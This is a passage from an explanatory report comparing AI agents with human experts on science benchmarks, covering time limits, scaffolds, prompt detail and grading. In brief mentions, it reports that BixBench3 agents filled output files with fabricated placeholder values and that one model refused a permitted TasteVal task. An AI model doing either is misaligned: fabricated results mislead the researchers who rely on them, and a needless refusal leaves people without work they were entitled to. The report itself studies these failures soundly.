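The conditions favoured the people, who could use any tool except AI chat, while the models had no tools. Many questions in the four categories that involved searching papers and databases or handling DNA sequences required tools, so part of the gap came from missing software. The questions about figures, tables and laboratory protocols didn't need tools, which makes the human lead there more convincing. People did well on the figure questions, where all the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance.

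On the hardest questions, the human baseline may instead have been too low. LAB-Bench included 41 Cloning Scenarios, each of which Rodriques expected to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. These mattered most to his argument because he believed that high accuracy on them would probably be enough to show that a system could help biologists. But the human evaluators often decided that the questions weren't worth their time, so Rodriques warned that the baseline might be "unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists".

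A score depends on how testers count skipped questions. Suppose a biologist attempts 15 of the 41 scenarios and gets 12 right, while a model attempts all 41 and gets 16 right. Accuracy, which counts all the questions, is 29% for the biologist and 39% for the model. Precision, which counts only attempted questions, is 80% for the biologist and still 39% for the model. Neither figure shows how many scenarios the biologist could have solved with a good reason to attempt them all.

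A human baseline that was too low did little harm in 2024 because the models still scored below it, but it would have become misleading as soon as a model passed it. Rodriques expected the difficulty to persist and thought human baselines might stop being meaningful on harder tasks.

### RE-Bench and the time allowed

On long tasks, whether people or models score higher can depend on the time limit alone. The standard example is RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from METR with seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making low-level code run faster. Experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. According to Kwa and colleagues, METR told them to score as high as they could and allowed them to use AI tools.

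The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company, the best of them scored on average four times as high as the experts with a two-hour limit. With longer limits, the experts overtook them. *PaperBench* (2025), in which agents and people try to reproduce AI papers, also found that the leader depended on the time allowed. o1 was ahead early on, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, but were ahead after 24 hours.

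METR later converted RE-Bench scores to pass or fail. A run passes if it reaches the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists the results from METR's published logs.

| Model | Share of runs that reached the experts' average |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

o1-preview was one of the models that had looked so strong at two hours, yet it almost never reached what experts averaged in a working day. Opus 4.6, which is no longer a current model, nearly always did. The experts' lead at eight hours has therefore gone, at least over the average expert. The best experts may have scored well above the average, and later models may have seen tasks that date from 2024.

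Newer tests also show models ahead on work of this type. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts at AI research tasks with less than half the computing time. The goal in these tasks, as in RE-Bench's, is to optimize a number that a program can calculate. Models did worse on tasks in METR's November 2026 tests that depend more on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful.

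In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research workflows, experts with PhDs needed 39 hours to complete all the tasks, and models took between 7 and 26 hours. However, the models' success rate was far below the experts'.

Time limits can also change how models rank. On *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific code, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks after ten minutes, compared with 25.9% for Anthropic's Fable. Fable moved ahead after about 31 minutes.

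As scientists come to use AI for most of their work, an expert without it becomes a less realistic baseline. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead randomly assigns people to work with one of two models. Those with Claude Fable 5 sped up a training script as much in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. This measures how much more useful the newer model is to a researcher, but not how either model compares with a person, because nobody in the pilot worked without AI.

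### When no expert has taken the test

OpenAI's published results for FrontierScience, LifeSciBench and GeneBench-Pro compare models with one another, not with scientists who attempted the same tasks. Experts wrote and reviewed the FrontierScience problems, and hundreds rated LifeSciBench's tasks, but neither activity measured how well experts would score. A biologist who rates the yeast task as realistic could still fail it by overlooking the dried-out wells.

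An estimate of expert hours, such as GeneBench-Pro's 20 to 40 hours per problem, is a different kind of substitute for testing experts. It describes the size of a job, but an expert could spend 30 hours on a problem and still get it wrong. Koch and colleagues mention a software benchmark with estimates of 40 to 400 hours, and timing real people on tasks that long would hardly be practical.

Even measured human completion times are uncertain. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long people took to complete it, and calculates each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that the ratings use only successful attempts, and rough estimates where nobody succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts makes the models' horizons 28% to 47% longer. If the ratings were systematically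 wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' growth rate is much less sensitive to such errors.

Benchmark designers have a good reason for not testing human experts, since each problem in a specialised benchmark needs experts in that method and there may be only a few of them. Some will have written or reviewed the problem, which rules them out. Two attempts at each of GeneBench-Pro's 129 problems, at 30 hours per attempt, would also take 7,740 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. This would cost about $920,000 at $119 an hour, the rate that Jaffe and Sherburn use for their experts.

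A score without a human baseline is still useful for comparing models, following progress and estimating time savings. Even with a baseline, a lab may not know how the model compares with its own staff. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a METR researcher noted that a model can match an expert reference score without matching an expert in the setting a user cares about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, accepts a missing baseline if the developer explains why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or infeasible and provides another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or experts' views on what a given score would mean.

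None of this supports a claim about how models compare with experts. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro's 31.5% on GeneBench-Pro would be far below expert level if specialists scored 90%, but above it if they scored 25%. A specialist score that low is conceivable, given how often professionals failed METR's tasks.

Even a small baseline would show which of the two is closer to the truth. If 20 specialists each attempted one randomly chosen GeneBench-Pro problem in their own field, their pass rate would have a standard error of at most 11 points. That is precise enough to easily distinguish 90% from 25%, though not 35% from 31.5%. The baseline would take about 600 hours of work and cost about $71,000.

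## How much the test decides for the model

In any comparison with experts or other models, the tester chooses the software around the model, the computing budget and how much of the method to reveal. These choices can change a score more than a new model generation does. They also limit what we can learn about autonomy from the score, because the model doesn't have to make the decisions that the tester has already made.

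### The same model in different scaffolds

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce results from published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In its hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code and data, and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. A Princeton team built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which includes CORE-Bench, to compare models inside identical scaffolds.

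Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code, and it scored 78%, as the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. With a third, general-purpose scaffold it scored 33%, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The Claude Code run was also the cheapest, with a total cost of $87 compared with $169 for the CORE-Agent run in the team's ranking, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

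The scores are consistent with one run on each of 45 tasks, so 42% and 78% correspond to 19 and 35 tasks solved. Even if the two scaffolds had as few solved tasks in common as possible, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

The team later raised the 78% to 95% after checking the failures by hand. The grading program had marked answers wrong for tiny rounding differences and for valid readings of vague questions. The team accepted eight answers and removed a task whose data had disappeared from the web, which left two failures in 44 tasks. These grading faults had been much less apparent when the best agents scored about 20%. The 42% has not been corrected, so the scaffold's effect is the difference between it and the uncorrected 78%.

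The effect of switching to Claude Code varied by model.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 looks worse at this work than Opus 4.1 if you see only the CORE-Agent scores. But Opus 4.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks with Claude Code as with CORE-Agent. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code, a drop that could easily be chance.

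The Princeton team isn't sure why the scaffold mattered so much for Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and get in the way of stronger ones. Results from another benchmark suggest that a scaffold doesn't necessarily suit a model just because the same developer made both. In *ASI-Bench*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran Chinese models both in their developers' own scaffolds and in Claude Code. MiMo V2.5 Pro averaged 16.2 points out of 100 in MiMo Code and 23.3 in Claude Code, and Kimi K2.7 averaged 19.7 in Kimi Code and 27.3 in Claude Code. The newer Kimi K3 scored about the same in both.

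Testers therefore have to choose between two imperfect comparisons. Using one scaffold for every model keeps conditions equal but can badly underrate a model that works poorly in it. Using each company's own scaffold shows what a customer would get, but the score then reflects the company's software as well as its model.

### The computing budget

Most agents do better when they can use more computing power. More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on FrontierScience's Research problems from 18% to 25%. On ASI-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.9 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and 51.6 at "ultra" on projects where it had to choose its own methods. A run cost about $684 at xhigh and $1,550 at ultra. Claude Opus 5 scored 40.7, nearly the same as Sol at xhigh, in a single run that cost about four times as much ($2,728).

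More time helps only if the agent can use it. TasteVal, a set of AI research tasks by Jaffe and Sherburn, gives each run 40 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen solution after 30 hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. A shorter time limit would have hidden part of Claude Fable 5.1's advantage.

Money and time are also poor measures of effort. In early TasteVal experiments, a small change to how the scaffold reused earlier text cut the cost of running the tested model by about four-fifths without changing its performance.

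### Taking the instructions away

ASI-Bench tests how much agents depend on human instructions. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, built 60 research projects in 11 fields, from mathematics to medicine, and wrote several prompts for each. Within a project, the goal, data, required outputs and grading stay the same, but the prompts differ in how much of the method they give. The team ran 12 models in 18 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning setting. The table shows the average scores and illustrates each condition with invented prompts for the yeast task.

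| What the agent receives | How it might look for the yeast plate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The full method | "Compare the edge wells with the centre, drop those that dried out, then average the rest and calculate the slowdown" | 50.91 |
| The general method | "Correct for effects of position on the plate" | 29.10 |
| Only the goal and data | "How much does the drug slow growth?" | 26.62 |
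| The goal and data, plus distractions | The same question, with colleagues' wrong guesses and unrelated chat | 26.99 |

These are mean scores with partial credit, so 26.62 doesn't mean that agents completed about a quarter of the projects.

In one of the real projects, the agent has to predict how a complicated two-dimensional pattern will change over time. The full prompt gives the equation that governs the pattern and the formulas for solving it numerically. The general-method prompt describes the kinds of terms in the equation and suggests three families of solver, but leaves out the equation. In the third condition, the agent gets only the observations, the system's parameters, the goal and a list of outputs. The distracting version suggests several wrong equations and adds chatter about sports and semiconductor markets.

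Removing the detailed procedure lowered agents' scores by 21.8 points on average, while removing the general method as well lowered them by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a working procedure rather than choosing the method.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the results. In the pattern project, the full prompt provides the equation as well as the steps, so an agent without the full prompt must also infer the equation from the data. Likewise, an agent told to look for dried-out edge wells doesn't have to discover that edge wells can dry out. Part of the 21.8 points therefore reflects the difficulty of working out what is going on, which is a different skill from applying a known method.

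The 2.5-point drop is also hard to interpret, because it measures how much naming a method helps an agent that doesn't have the procedure. The drop could be small because the agent can't carry out the method even when it knows the name, or because the method is standard in the field and the agent thinks of it anyway. Only the second explanation would mean that agents choose methods well.

The average also hides differences between models. Without the general method, Kimi K3 in Claude Code lost 7.5 points and GPT-5.5 lost 6.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol at ultra gained 2.0. Scores typically varied by two to four points between runs, so Sol's gain may be noise.

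Agents used the most tokens (the units of text that models process) when they had the general method but no procedure. They used 59% more in that case than with full instructions, and 25% more with only the goal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that naming a method can commit an agent to one approach while leaving it to work out all the details. A scientist who delegates work may therefore do better to explain the method fully or leave the choice open than to just name a method.

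It is unclear whether stronger models depend less on guidance. When given only the goal and data, GPT-5.5 kept 51% of the score it had with full instructions, while GPT-5.6 Sol kept 65% at xhigh and 72% at ultra. But Claude Opus 4.8 kept 60% and the newer Opus 5 kept 56%, though the Opus 5 figure comes from one run.

A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the prompt contained. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much weaker model, scored 51.9 in Claude Code with full instructions, about the same as Sol at ultra with none. Benchmarks whose prompts specify the tools and settings, as BixBench3's do, are close to the full-method condition, so their scores probably overstate how well the same agent would do with only a question and the data.

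### Choosing the next experiment in biology

In ASI-Bench, the agents analyse existing data. Scientists also have to decide which data to collect next. LabBench, which Reilly and colleagues built at their company, Gamow Labs, tests this decision. It gives the agent the records that existed when a laboratory had to choose its next step, and the agent has to commit to one.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 41% overall, but results varied widely across the 406 criteria. Across the five agents tested, the pass rate was 47% on criteria about identifying what something is, such as what a measurement represents, and 21% on criteria about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

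The zero comes from only 13 criteria, which is not much evidence. Even if the criteria were independent, an agent with a true success rate of 20% would miss all 13 about once in 18 attempts. They may also come from only a few decisions, since the tasks that ask for a design account for 61 criteria, or about three tasks' worth. Each agent attempted each task only once. Agents also didn't fail every important decision, since Astra met 52% of the 23 criteria that Reilly and colleagues label "core decision".

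In one task, four compounds kill cells, and one of them triggers an unusually strong early signal in the NF-κB pathway. Nobody has tested whether this signal causes the cell death or only accompanies it. The laboratory chose to test that first. Four of the five agents designed the right experiment but ranked it second. GeneBench-Pro's agents had a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it.

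Reilly and colleagues then selected five tasks in which every agent had made the wrong core decision and added one sentence of direction to each prompt. For the NF-κB task, the sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." GPT-6 Astra then made the right decision in all five tasks.

| Task | Astra's score without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
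| Next two experiments on a drug response | 20% | 75% |
| Review of a chromosome model | 23% | 64% |
| Choice of candidate gene transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Evidence on gene regulation across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choice of DNA preparation method | 35% | 40% |

Reilly and colleagues infer that the models have the biological knowledge but don't reliably recall it. The hints do show that these five decisions weren't impossible, which is a real concern when no agent met 182 of the 406 criteria. But people who knew the laboratory's decision wrote the hints. An agent that has already ranked the right experiment second needs little more than a rule for choosing between its top two. In a real laboratory, somebody has to know that rule and see that it applies, and the hint removes the need for the model to do either.

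The experiment also had no control for trying again. Each hinted task ran once, and rerunning the original prompt, or adding a neutral sentence such as "check your ranking carefully", might also have reversed some of the decisions. Five reversals out of five are unlikely to be luck alone, but the size of the hints' effect is uncertain.

Gamow Labs has a commercial interest in these results because it sells this kind of data, and its announcement ends with an offer to produce such tasks at scale. A benchmark that models fail despite having the knowledge to succeed is good advertising for training data that would close the gap. This interest is a reason to want an independent replication, though it isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

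### Choosing the next experiment in AI research

TasteVal gives a much more favourable picture of the same skill. Jaffe and Sherburn separate the choice of experiments from the programming. The model under test, the "Researcher", describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of computing on one H100 or 120 hours have passed.

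Human experts worked under the same limits and with the same Coder, but couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, which works out to three for each of the eight tasks, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. They also paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand.

The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a final score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The average over tasks is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another average to √(8 × 0.5) = 2.

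Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide because multipliers often vary greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing it with the experts on the other seven gives a similar multiplier, 2.25. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run.

The separate Coder doesn't seem to have distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself in Claude Code, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it used the Coder. The uncertainty range still allows for a moderate difference, though even a large one would have been unsurprising after the CORE-Bench results.

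More thinking between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn modified the scaffold so that Opus 5.0 had to produce at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. With this change, the model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, although the uncertainty range includes no improvement.

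Even in TasteVal, experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at checking whether an improvement was due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored single improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets a run's random choices), so it was more likely to mistake a lucky result for a real improvement.

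The models also won without inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' submissions by searching the literature for each component. Many combined known techniques or adjusted a known recipe, a few changed a technique's structure, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, and about 72% of them combined known techniques, so TasteVal's tasks seem to reward skilled recombination by both people and models.

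### Why the two results differ

Opus 5.5 was evaluated on both tests, so a difference between models can't explain why it looks weak in LabBench and better than experts in TasteVal. However, TasteVal's 2.3 compares the model with people, while LabBench's 41% is the share of rubric points it earned, with no human score for comparison. If biologists from other laboratories met 30% of the criteria, Opus 5.5 would be ahead of people on both tests.

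Outside biologists would probably lose points too, because experts often disagree about what to do next. Anthropic measured this disagreement for TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals for which experienced researchers had picked the better one. Anthropic looked for cases on which people agree, but still estimates that another researcher would match the benchmark's choice only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LabBench grades agents against one laboratory's decision, whereas TasteVal counts an unusual experiment as good if it leads to a better result, even if an expert would not have chosen it.

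Models also look weak in another test that scores them against what people did. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Some proposals that didn't match may have been good ideas that nobody pursued.

Disagreement between experts probably doesn't explain all of LabBench's low scores, though. Testing whether a signal causes cell death before building on it is sound science in any laboratory. In another task, every agent chose a DNA sample for its larger main peak and overlooked a broad shoulder of uncut fragments. The laboratory chose a sample with a slightly smaller peak and no such shoulder, which looks like the better choice on the evidence the agents had.

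The chance to learn from mistakes may matter more. An agent in TasteVal gets a score within minutes of finishing most experiments, and can try something else if the first idea fails. In LabBench it has to commit once, without seeing any result. An agent that always put the best experiment second would fail every LabBench criterion about what to do first, but in TasteVal it would lose only the time the first experiment took. Four of the five agents made this mistake in the NF-κB task.

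Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The models no longer saw their scores and had to judge their own progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had access to their scores. But both multipliers fell by more than half, which suggests that clear feedback accounts for a good part of the models' success.

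In biology, feedback is also slow and expensive, because cells take time to grow and each experiment uses up weeks and material. An agent that needs several attempts to find the right experiment is therefore much less useful there, even if it would beat an expert when attempts are quick and inexpensive.

It is harder to tell how much the choice of field affects the results. AI companies have more reason to train models for AI research than for drug discovery, and the training data probably includes more about it. But models also seem able to design good studies outside AI research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies in political economy than those a leading political scientist had published. The models mostly failed to choose better research questions, but TasteVal doesn't test that skill because it supplies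 the research problem.

The most informative next step would be to give LabBench's tasks to biologists who don't know the laboratories' decisions. If they also met about 40% of the criteria, the gap between the two tests would mostly reflect the scoring. If they met 80%, models really would be weak at choosing experiments without feedback.

### Predicting a result before running the experiment

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out can skip it and spend the time on one whose result is uncertain. OpenAI's Bio-Probe tests this ability by having models predict whether unpublished experiments supported a hypothesis.

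Bio-Probe avoids some of the problems in both LabBench and TasteVal. It grades each prediction against the experiment's outcome, so the grade doesn't depend on one laboratory's preferences. The model also works in biology and without repeated feedback. But predicting results is only part of choosing an experiment, which also depends on what each experiment costs and what its result would change.

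Turner quotes no score for Bio-Probe. With only 21 results, a score of 70% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 90%. Interpreting the score would also require knowing how many hypotheses the experiments supported. If they supported 15 of the 21, a model that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time without understanding the biology.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a larger test of the same ability in AI research. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four TasteVal tasks, and measured the errors relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the previous score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.61. Because identical experiments vary randomly, even perfect knowledge would leave an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and their error falls by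 about 0.05 per year.

That progress is much slower than the growth in TasteVal's multiplier, which has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so better prediction alone probably doesn't explain why models have become so much more efficient. The prediction task was also easier than Bio-Probe's in one respect, because the models could see the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. A biologist with a new hypothesis often has no such scores to extrapolate from.

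## Whole studies, from raw data to conclusion

When a model only chooses an experiment or predicts its result, a scientist can check that one decision before acting on it. An agent that does a whole study makes dozens of decisions in a row, and nobody corrects an early mistake before later steps depend on it. Tests of whole studies therefore come closest to showing whether a model can do research alone. They differ mainly in how much of the original researchers' work the agent receives.

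### Reproduction, rediscovery and open problems

Evaluators can test an agent by having it reproduce a known study from a description, rediscover a known finding without seeing the paper, or work on a question that nobody has answered. For the yeast drug, these tests might look like this.

| Design | What the agent gets | What it has to work out | What graders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The plate readings and the published method | How to turn the description into a working analysis | Whether each result matches the published one |
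| Rediscovery | The readings, earlier papers and the question | The method, and that the edge wells dried out | Whether the findings match a paper the agent hasn't seen |
| Open problem | The published study and a new question, such as why the drug slows growth | The method and the answer | Whether the work is honest and complete, and meets conditions that an expert wrote beforehand |

A test is harder to grade when the agent is given less information. Graders can check nearly every step of a reproduction against a published result, but an open problem has no published result to compare with the agent's answer.

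PaperBench, from 2025, is an early benchmark for reproducing research. Agents received a machine-learning paper and had to write the code from scratch and rerun the experiments. The papers' authors helped write the grading rubrics. Because each paper contained the question, the method and the results, the benchmark measured how well an agent could implement someone else's design.

### BixBench3: 20 biology studies from raw data

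In BixBench3, Koch and colleagues give agents the objective, methods and raw data of a published biology study. Many tasks start from the output of a sequencing machine. The agent might count the sequenced fragments that belong to each gene, test which genes are more active in one group of samples than in another, and then look for biological processes those genes share. Each step produces a file, and a program compares it with the corresponding file from the published study. The 20 tasks have 4 to 14 graded files each, 138 in total. The score is the share of files that match the published ones closely enough to support the same scientific interpretation.

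The datasets range from 7 to 241 gigabytes. An average run took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the largest took 24 hours and cost $525.

None of the 13 models reached 50% at release in August 2026. The leaderboard that Koch and colleagues maintain now has 20 models, the newest from mid-October, and three have passed 50%.

| Model | Mean score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.3% | $59 |
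| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.5% | $65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.2% | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | $44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | $34 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0% | $15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.6% | $41 |

Agents did much worse on large datasets. Koch and colleagues report an average of 36% on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 10% on larger ones. The 10% comes from only about three of the 20 tasks, judging by the 13 models' overall average of about 32%.

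The effect of long chains of analysis is less clear. Files that agents made directly from the raw data, in one stage, scored 30%, and files that needed three or more stages scored 24%. Compounding errors would produce such a decline, but two-stage files seem to have scored higher than either group. The paper reports an average of 36% for one- and two-stage files combined, so if both averages count files in the same way, the two-stage files alone must have scored about 44%. They may have scored higher because a list of affected genes can stay correct despite small errors in the counts behind it, or because the studies with many two-stage files are easier.

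To find out why runs failed, Koch and colleagues had a judge model label each run with up to ten failures from a fixed list. In the lowest-scoring quarter of runs, agents quit early about twice as often as in runs overall and got stuck repeating a failed step 2.2 times as often. They also had more trouble setting up the software, and more often worked with incomplete data or filled the output files with synthetic or placeholder values. In the best 65 runs, agents quit early only once and never got stuck. The judge had access to the grades, which may have made it more likely to report faults in low-scoring runs, so the true differences could be smaller.

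BixBench3 scores fabricated output the same as missing output, because neither matches the published file. For a laboratory, fabricated output is much worse, because a missing file is obvious but invented numbers in the right format look like a real result.

### ResearchClawBench: the paper is hidden

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 40 rediscovery tasks in ten fields. For each task, experts chose a published paper, hid it from the agent, and supplied the raw data and related literature. The agent has to plan the analysis, carry it out and write a report.

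In one astronomy task, the agent gets measurements of the mass and spin of two black holes. It has to work out which masses a hypothetical lightweight particle can't have, since particles with those masses would have slowed the black holes' spin. The paper is hidden from the agent, but the task description names the general statistical approach, so the agent doesn't have to work out the whole method itself.

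A judge model scores each report from 0 to 100 against the hidden paper. A score of 50 means the agent's evidence is as good as the paper's, and a higher score means it is better.

The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5, far below the standard of the papers. The points reflect how strong the judge considers each piece of evidence, so this score doesn't mean that the agent recovered 43% of the papers' findings. Among 17 models run with a plain scaffold, Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 20.7. Taking the highest score on each task from any of the 17 would raise the average only to 26.5. All these models date from May 2026 or earlier, and current ones would very likely do better.

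A physics task shows a typical shortfall. Agents had to estimate how faithfully a quantum processor ran random circuits. The highest-scoring agent, which got 27.45 points, correctly found that fidelity falls as circuits get longer. The hidden paper had also confirmed the estimates with several other methods and predicted the fidelity from the error rates of individual operations. The agent did only part of that confirmation and did not make the prediction.

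The reports looked much better than they were. The agents averaged between 72 and 76 out of 100 on a separate scale for professionalism, so a polished report is poor evidence that the study was done well.

### FrontierPhysics: research from a short brief

For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research projects into 56 tasks. They report spending an average of about 270 days on each original project. The agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, with a goal and sometimes a few questions to explore, but no method. It has up to ten hours to read the literature, plan and do the work, and hand in numerical results and a paper.

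A program checks the numbers, and a judge model grades the paper against a rubric. A run passes only if every number is within its tolerance and the paper meets all of the rubric's compulsory criteria. An agent therefore can't make up for a wrong central result with points on minor criteria, as it can under some of LifeSciBench's rubrics.

Each model attempted every task three times, for 168 runs.

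| Model | All numbers correct | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% |

Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 77 runs but passed only 46 of them. In the other 31, its work or its paper failed a criterion that the task's author considered essential. A test that checked only the numbers would have made the model look much closer to doing publishable research.

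Gemini 4 Argon leads BixBench3, where agents follow a published method, but passes only one run in twelve here. Differences in field and scaffold could explain some of this gap, but it suggests that how well a model follows a method is a poor predictor of how well it can devise one.

Physicists also read all 168 runs of GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting and classified the 143 failures. A lack of rigour contributed to 48% of them, poor physical intuition to 34%, weak use of the literature to 27% and missed or misunderstood instructions to 26%. In a typical lapse of rigour, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Plain physics mistakes were less common.

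### Into the Unknown: questions without a known answer

The 15 problems in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) come from ten scientists, most of whom work or used to work at US national laboratories. Starting from their own papers, they proposed follow-up studies that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. Another is to replace a rule-of-thumb function in a model of the forces between atoms with one that has a physical justification.

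The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, a list of every condition the new paper must meet, and the direction to pursue, so it doesn't have to choose the question. It has internet access and no time limit. If it stops before finishing, the testers can relaunch it up to five times.

Without an answer key, Lee and colleagues grade three things:

- integrity: whether the code and logs support what the paper reports
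- completeness: whether the agent handed in everything it was supposed to
- sufficiency: whether the result meets the scientist's conditions for success

A submission is valid only if it meets every criterion under all three headings. GPT-6 Astra applied the criteria four times to each submission.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None was valid or met all of the scientist's conditions for success, and only one was complete. Only 21 met every integrity criterion: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5.

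The papers may still have had value. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the integrity criteria and 84% of the others, and a long list of criteria leaves many chances to miss one. If meeting 90% of the conditions for success were enough, four of its 15 papers would qualify. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate, such as a plan dated to prove that the agent wrote it before running the experiments. A paper without such a plan could still contain a useful result, but readers would have to trust that the agent hadn't chosen its analysis to suit the outcome.

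### When a sound analysis scores low

Some low scores may come from a valid analysis that differs from the original, like that of the biologist who got 27% for the yeast plate. Giving an agent more freedom increases the number of such analyses it could choose.

Koch and colleagues specify the methods in BixBench3 to avoid this. This removes most of the alternatives, along with most of the agent's scientific decisions. But the published files can still contain errors, and instructions rarely settle every detail. The scores suggest that some files may be impossible to reproduce. Ten models from six companies all score between 46% and 52%, and GPT-6 Astra is only about one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it passes three times as many runs on FrontierPhysics. We would expect this if the instructions weren't enough to reproduce much of the remaining half. But models with similar totals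 often succeed on different tasks, so at least some of the files that each model misses can be reproduced. Having two bioinformaticians work independently from the same instructions would give a better estimate of the highest realistic score.

*ResearchClawBench* treats the hidden paper as a reference study rather than the only right answer, and lets an agent score higher than the paper. But experts built each rubric item around something specific in that paper. In the benchmark's analysis of 280 runs, one of the most common errors is "experiment design mismatch", meaning the agent's procedure, comparison or validation differed from the paper's. Some of those choices were surely bad, but the label doesn't separate them from choices that were merely different, so the objection is strongest against this benchmark.

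FrontierPhysics has the best evidence on this question because people read the runs. They found that the graders had wrongly failed nine of GPT-6 Astra's 168 runs. Those nine were only 6% of its failures, but correcting them raised its successes by more than a third, from 25 to 34. The team then repaired the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected runs. The team also graded the physicists' own papers for 33 of the tasks, and these earned 96.2% on average. People can therefore meet the criteria, but the same physicists wrote the rubrics, so this is weak evidence that a different valid approach would pass.

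Into the Unknown has no original analysis to match and gives the agent all the conditions in advance, but nobody knows whether the scientists' targets are achievable. Of the 135 papers, 83 missed them. Some of these failures may be correct negative results, because if a method can't be improved in the way its inventor hopes, even a careful and honest agent would miss the target, as would a human researcher.

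### How long runs go wrong

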